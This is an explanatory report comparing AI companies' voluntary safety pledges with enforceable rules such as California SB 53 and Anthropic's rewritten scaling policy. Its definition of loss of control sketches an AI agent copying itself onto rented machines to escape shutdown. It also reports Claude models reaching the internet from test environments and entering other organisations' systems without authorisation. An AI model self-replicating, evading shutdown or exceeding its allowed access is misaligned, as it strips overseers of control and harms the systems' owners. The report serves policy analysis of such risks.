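# AI Developers' Voluntary Pledges on Extreme Risk and Shared Benefits, Compared with Enforceable Rules

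## What the pledges cover and what makes a promise enforceable

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, tell governments and the public about the risks, and share the benefits beyond their own shareholders and customers. Most of these promises are voluntary pledges, meaning that no law required the company to make them. Over the same years, several US states and the European Union passed laws that cover some of the same subjects. These laws are enforceable rules, because a regulator, prosecutor, court or private party can compel a company to follow them or penalise it for breaking them. It is not obvious in advance whether pledges or laws do more to make companies open about extreme risk, since a law may require little and a company may keep a pledge that no one can enforce.

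### Frontier developers, superintelligence and loss of control

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Lawmakers want a test that a company can apply to itself before it starts training, so they use computation and revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at models whose training takes more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither number measures danger, since computation is a proxy for a model's ability and revenue is a proxy for whether a company can afford the paperwork.

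Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ in ways that would matter if they were written into a rule. OpenAI described systems capable of "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI" in an April 2026 policy paper, quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026). Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported on the same paper but left out the part about assistance, which makes the definition much harder to meet. A system that beats every unaided mathematician meets the shorter definition, but it doesn't meet the longer one if a mathematician with an AI assistant can keep up.

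The definition also affects which rules a company will accept. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI asked for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on AI with around the capabilities of that time, and discussed superintelligence separately. By November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it was arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which would require someone to measure that relative capability.

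The term "super intelligence" can also mislead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed the same day, therefore applies to current frontier models.

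Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to run its servers, and the agent copies itself onto rented machines elsewhere. Engineers switch off the original, but the copies keep working because nobody can find them all, and they open new accounts as fast as anyone closes the old ones.

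Experts roughly agree on that picture but disagree about which cases it covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It also allows that people might cause this deliberately by releasing a highly autonomous system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar with its definition of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording does not require the loss to be permanent.

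Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control in laws, policy reports and research papers and found no consensus. They proposed grading events by their severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as bad as possible, and they give human extinction as an example.

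A company's promise to report "loss of control" may cover many incidents or very few, depending on how the term is defined. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. A US Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues would define loss of control to include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers all four cases. The Singapore wording would cover them only if there was no clear way to bring the models back under control. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it.

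### Four things a company can disclose

A company's promise to be open about extreme risk can refer to its plans, test results, incidents, or view of the overall danger, and different people get to see each of these.

Developers publish their plans in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to post one on their websites, though they may redact trade secrets and security details. A framework describes what a company intends to do but includes very little about how its models have behaved.

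Companies publish test results with each model in a system card, which SB 53 accepts in place of the transparency report it requires. The weakness is that the duty to publish begins only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so a model that only its own staff use needs no card. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and those summaries stay confidential. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that may also give the federal government early access to models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the framework as a continuation of the Biden administration's approach, with the emphasis now on cybersecurity and national security.

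Where the law requires companies to report safety incidents, the reports go mainly to government in confidence. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 the public will get a yearly summary that names no company. Most of the events the statute lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, so it may well not cover an AI agent that hacks into a stranger's server and hurts nobody. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have nonetheless announced incidents of roughly that sort themselves, so the public has depended a good deal on the companies' own decisions to disclose them.

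Companies have no standard document for stating how likely they think a catastrophe is or whether they expect their safety methods to hold. The public hears these views in essays and speeches, at times the companies choose. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Analysts and former officials whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) saw a bid for public favour and for influence over the companies' own safety rules, with elections and stock market listings approaching. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. The warnings could be both convenient and sincere. Outsiders cannot tell from a speech whether a company's directors are hearing the same thing in private.

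Under the White House Accord, the fuller account would go to the board. Mascellino describes four layers of control, none of which is a report to the public. The last is an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the safety teams and from internal and external auditors. SB 53 does not require companies to publish an overall estimate of the danger either, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

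### Five questions for every promise

Five questions apply to every pledge and every law: what exactly the company must do, to whom it owes this, by when it must act, who checks, and what happens if it fails to comply.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the head of OpenAI, wrote on its behalf that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The pledge may be sincere, but it doesn't specify a document, a recipient or a deadline. Nobody is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps it, and there is no penalty if OpenAI doesn't. A one-line blog post six months after a change would arguably satisfy it.

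By contrast, anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise such as "we will publish the report by the release date". But the company could keep it by publishing two uninformative pages, so a testable promise isn't necessarily worth making. SB 53 is a closer match for Altman's sentence because it also deals with a company changing its own rules, but it requires a document and sets a deadline. When a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

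Small changes in wording can also decide whether a promise applies. The pledges that companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best when more companies signed that September. Under the July wording, a company slightly behind its rivals could keep releasing new models that the pledges didn't cover.

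Wang and colleagues also found that vague promises take a lot of work to check. The eight White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents for evidence. Some vagueness remained. For example, one indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and people could disagree about what "empowers" means. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work but never published proof, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish any. The researchers recommend that future pledges state a specific goal, say what evidence would show that the company has met it, and let the public verify the result.

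Deadlines matter most for benefit pledges, the promises that the gains from advanced AI will go to people beyond a company's owners and customers. Altman says OpenAI's goal is for as many people as possible to have "truly general AI". Because the goal has no date or number, no one will ever be able to show that the company has missed it.

### How a promise gains legal force

It matters who receives a promise, because a promise to the world at large usually gives no one in particular the right to sue. There are five main ways around this problem.

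- A statute can turn the promised act into a duty and give a public official the power to seek penalties.
- If the company writes the promise into a contract with a customer, an investor or a government, the other side can sue for breach.
- Charity law holds a nonprofit to the purposes it has declared, and a state attorney general can go to court if its directors use its assets for something else.
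- Consumer protection law lets regulators act against a company whose public claims deceive the people who buy its products.
- Securities law makes a company answerable to investors for false or misleading statements that bear on the value of its shares, and statements about safety can be among them.

The promises range from voluntary to binding, and many lie in between. Near the voluntary end, a company writes its own commitments, reports on itself and changes the text when it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) graded the frontier labs' voluntary commitments on six aspects of institutional design and failed them on four, while the EU's AI Act failed on none. The grades are judgement calls, and the paper notes that a stricter reviewer could have failed the labs on a fifth aspect.

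Trump called the White House Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Still, six executives signed a specific list of controls alongside the president, and that is probably harder to drop quietly than a line in a blog post.

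SB 53 is a statute with civil penalties, but part of what it requires depends on what companies choose to write. A large developer must comply with its own safety framework. The law lists the topics the framework must address but lets the company decide how strict to be on each. The company can later weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A promise can also become more binding without any change in its wording. A privately owned company may publish a sentence about safety and think of it as public relations. If the company repeats the sentence after going public, an investor who loses money can cite it in a lawsuit.

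## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges, and how far they were kept

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The 2024 Seoul pledge repeats all eight commitments in shortened form, so gaps in the original wording carried over.

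### The eight White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text, which is only a few pages long. The companies promised to:

1. "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
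3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
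8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The second White House commitment is weaker than its heading suggests. The heading refers to sharing information about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. In the text below it, companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and good practice. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, and companies will engage with governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep the only firm promise in the text by joining a forum, even if it never told anyone there about a dangerous capability.

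Under the sixth commitment, which is more specific, companies must publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations they ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them. It should also cover significant limits on the model's performance, its effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial tests used to decide whether the model was fit to release. Under the first commitment, companies also agreed to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. But the text sets no deadline for publishing them.

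The text hardly mentions loss of control. Its closest reference is to models' capacity to copy themselves, which it lists as a subject for red-teaming.

The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text doesn't specify whether a state law would count. The commitments remained in place after the Biden administration, which had obtained them, left office. Wang and colleagues note that the later repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them. Nobody had the job of monitoring them under Biden or his successor.

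### What the companies had published by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues did some of that monitoring themselves. They scored all 16 signers on their 30 indicators, using what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blamed much of it on the commitments' vagueness.

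The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

All 16 companies had published something about what their models could do. This part of the public reporting promise was easy to keep, because companies would want to publish that information anyway to sell their models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for publishing safety evaluations.

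Information sharing followed the commitment's weak wording fairly closely. Every company had joined a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's AI testing body. The researchers found evidence of nine companies sharing non-public information with other companies, but of only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing it with the government. Those two had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models. Meta maintained that it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers disagreed because they counted only non-public information.

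Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used (17% in the abstract, 22.9% in the results). The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the tables give it full marks. A low score is harder to interpret here than for the other commitments, because a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it in public. The researchers accept this, but they point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

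A high score can also be misleading. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

A year after the seven original signers made the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. The replies were brief, so they are limited evidence, but a company that had done work without publicizing it had good reason to tell her.

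These scores do not show that the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. The September signers had only two months less to act, and the researchers suspect that the commitments better suited the July signers' existing business. If so, much of the score measures what these companies would have done anyway.

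### What the companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments. The signers now included companies based outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. They added a promise that was not on the White House list, to decide in advance how much risk would be too much.

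AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered commitments, and the central ones form a sequence. A company first sets thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then assesses its models, including before release, and monitors how close each is to a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company follows a procedure written in advance and continues only if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could do that.

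Suppose a company that signed the Seoul pledge decides that its models must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its testers find that a new model does. The company adds filters and tests again. If the filtered model no longer gives that help, the company may release it. If testers keep getting past the filters, the company must stop developing the model and not release it. This promise is much stronger than anything in the White House text, but the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate", and the company decides whether "severe risks" include loss of control.

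Under the pledge, companies must also tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away more confidential business information than the benefit to society justifies. Any details they withhold should still go to trusted parties such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and check whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

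One promise did have a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

### Who published a framework

Several leading companies had frameworks before the Seoul pledge, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which published theirs in 2023. Others finished close to the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon's framework in its references under a file name ending in "final-2-9", which suggests that Amazon finished the document the day before the summit.

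METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also keeps a list of companies' published safety policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below combines the early 2025 version of that list with findings from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which checked seven of the original signers again in June 2026.

| Original signer | Early 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Published | Published |
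| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Published | Not covered |
| xAI | Draft only | Published |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI only | Not covered |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | Not covered |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | None |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | None | Not covered |

Four more companies joined the pledge after Seoul. By the time of METR's list, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

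METR, which recorded whether a document existed, found that nine of the sixteen original signers had produced a framework of the kind they promised by around the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by grading the content of the documents, and found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta passed METR's test but failed this one. The highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The group also found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, although the Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

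xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late twice. At best it had a draft by the deadline. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, wrote that the company published the draft at the February summit, but the file has 20 February in its name, ten days after the summit opened. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI did eventually publish a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, it has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and that connection was the main point of the Seoul pledge.

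Mistral and Z.ai had still published nothing sixteen months after the deadline. The consequences were a bad grade and some unfriendly press coverage.

Companies that did publish frameworks have also weakened their promises to stop. In March 2025, METR found that the frameworks commonly included commitments to halt development under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework drew the sharpest criticism. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI did endorse the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

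It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul pledge. The signers said that their approaches "may evolve" and promised to explain any changes publicly, but their promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. A company could rewrite its framework without breaking the pledge if it has not yet built a model that exceeds the old threshold. But the rewrite would make a breach much harder for outsiders to prove, because they would have to measure the company against a threshold it no longer recognises.

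### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented complaint under either pledge is that Google was late to publish a safety report for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no details of safety testing. Within days, Google made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

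On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that Google had already run safety tests. She said it had not published a report because the release was "experimental", and that it would publish one when the model went into full production. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued on 9 April that Google was breaking its White House commitment as well, because that commitment almost certainly covered a model this capable.

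Google published a model card, its name for a system card, 22 days after the release. According to TIME, the eight-page card had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with specific results. In it, Google said that outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

In the delayed results, Google reported that the model was notably better at assisting with high-impact cyberattacks and had "passed our early warning alert threshold", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. That threshold is set below the danger level, and Google concluded that the improvement was significant but not yet dangerous. People had been using the model for a month before they could learn this.

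In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, called the release "a dangerous precedent". Its signers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They asked Google to commit to a timetable for future safety reports and to adopt a more sensible definition of deployment, since calling a model experimental does not make it less available to the public. PauseAI also wanted to help future AI regulation pass, and wrote in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that holding the company accountable would do so.

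In response, Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and others. It now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the outside testers. It also confirmed that the British institute had received the model only after its release.

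The wording of the pledges supports Google more than the letter suggests. Neither pledge sets a deadline for safety reports, so a report that comes five weeks late still counts. The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deploying it, which Google says it did, but doesn't require the British government to test the model first. The complaint about the unnamed testers is stronger, because signers promised to explain how outsiders are involved, and "third-party external testers" explains little. But the text doesn't explicitly require names.

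The "experimental" defence is weaker. The White House commitment applies to significant "public releases", and a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users is hard to describe as anything else. A report also loses much of its value if it comes after people have started using the model. On a reasonable reading, Google complied with the wording of its promises but delayed the part that would have been most useful to the public. No one had the authority to rule on whether Google had complied, and the lawmakers could do little except publish their letter.

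OpenAI and xAI also released products without safety reports. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after releasing it in February 2025, and xAI had published none for its Grok 4 model by late August, more than a month after release. Peter Kyle, later the British technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration.

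### Where disclosure stands now

Two regular scorecards cover a wider range of disclosure than the pledges do. The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power used to build a model, its abilities and risks, and its use and effects after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant drop from the previous year.

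Some of the drop may come from changes to the index. The researchers replaced some indicators, made others harder to meet, and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the four, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, got 14 points each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shared any information about the risks of its models or what it does to reduce them. The index also covers subjects such as environmental impact, so a company's total is only a limited measure of its openness about catastrophic risk.

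The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, focuses more directly on extreme risk. For its July 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave American school grades, against an absolute standard, in the domains they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

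| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

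The three leading companies score much better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for keeping control of very advanced systems. They are fairly open about preparations that the experts consider inadequate. Small differences in the table don't mean much, since the institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

The information-sharing grade partly reflects the institute's own priorities. Two of its ten indicators are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could be open about its risks and still decline to endorse the letter.

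As with the zeros that Wang and colleagues gave, a low grade on either scorecard can mean that a company didn't disclose what it did, rather than that it did nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell silence from inaction, because companies control most of the evidence. It also can't verify what companies tell it, so it assumes that their official reports are true. A careful but secretive company can therefore score too low, and a careless company with a good communications team can score too high.

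In the first week of April 2025, for example, Google had not published safety evaluations of its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it says it had already run them. A score based on Google's public documents would have accurately reflected what the public knew, but would have given Google no credit for those evaluations.

The effort a company puts into reporting can also affect its score. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models for the Stanford index. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can point to evidence that an outsider might miss.

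A survey can sometimes show whether a company with no public policy has an unpublished one or none at all. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questions in 2026. OpenAI replied that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, though state law now obliges it to report some of them.

Information sharing between companies remains much harder to judge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell each other about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is roughly what the White House asked for in 2023. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved.

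## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2026 rewrite

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The company has published every version of the policy since September 2023, so outsiders can compare the wording.

### How the original policy worked

The policy listed capability thresholds, levels of ability that would make a model much more dangerous. For each threshold, it set out the protections Anthropic needed, grouped into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The last version before the rewrite, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible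 Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

One threshold concerned chemical and biological weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Under version 2.2, a test result led to action in roughly four steps:

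1. Anthropic tested how much a new model helped with the difficult stages of making a weapon.
2. The company then had to make a positive case that the model was safely below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed.
3. The model now needed ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers (separate AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who found ways around the filters, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.
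4. If those protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that were equally safe. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model and hold off training others as capable.

Anthropic reached the third step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, or by any insider compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic adopted it just before the standard first applied.

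An earlier revision had weakened the part of the policy most directly concerned with loss of control. The 2023 version automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing and faster preparation, explaining that the level of ability it first had in mind did not justify ASL-3.

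### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February. Four smaller revisions followed. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
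|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic stops, though it may lower the required safeguards if a rival reaches the same threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Duties for Anthropic | A shorter list of plans for Anthropic and a longer list of recommendations for the industry |
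| Goals for future safety work | No public roadmap | A public roadmap, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
| Published risk assessment | Reports on the capabilities and safeguards of particular models | A report on the whole company's models every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert input into assessments | A full public review under certain conditions |

Both of the remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such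 a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of all its researchers, and expects two rivals to do the same within months. One rival takes good precautions and the other takes hardly any. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because the careless rival can't show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic could continue, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy doesn't list. A footnote in the old policy, from October 2024, covered this case differently. If a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but would then have to acknowledge publicly how much risk AI systems posed overall. Otherwise, it had to stop.

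The new policy also sets conditions for citing competitors as a reason to go ahead. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because competitors would create that risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning and a comparison with those competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of the company's directors. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision.

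### What Anthropic will do alone

For each threshold, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The gap is small for basic chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to maintain specific protections and expects to meet the industry standard.

The gap between what the policy recommends and what Anthropic commits to is wider for loss of control. The policy has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage which permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't do this. Anthropic expects to be able to make that argument but doesn't guarantee it. It commits only to describing in its reports its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

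Under the recommendations for automated AI research, even a team backed by a leading state should be unlikely to steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it, and even the company's own chief executive should be unable to get around the rules on using it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

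Anthropic has already met one of these goals. It had aimed to build an internal method for getting past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways past them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic made the assessment itself. The policy calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says the company will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

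### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also found it hard to specify safeguards years ahead for models that nobody had built. It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to show rather than which controls it must have.

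The first reason supports making an exception to the rule better than it supports dropping the rule, and the old policy already had an exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and used that exception if needed. It now commits to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell, so it has made no promise to stop when it is unsure. But a promise that a company expects to break is of little use, and the public is better off knowing that Anthropic may not pause than relying on an assurance the company no longer believes.

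Some critics thought the policy had the wrong focus from the start. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic had always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing products. She said the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

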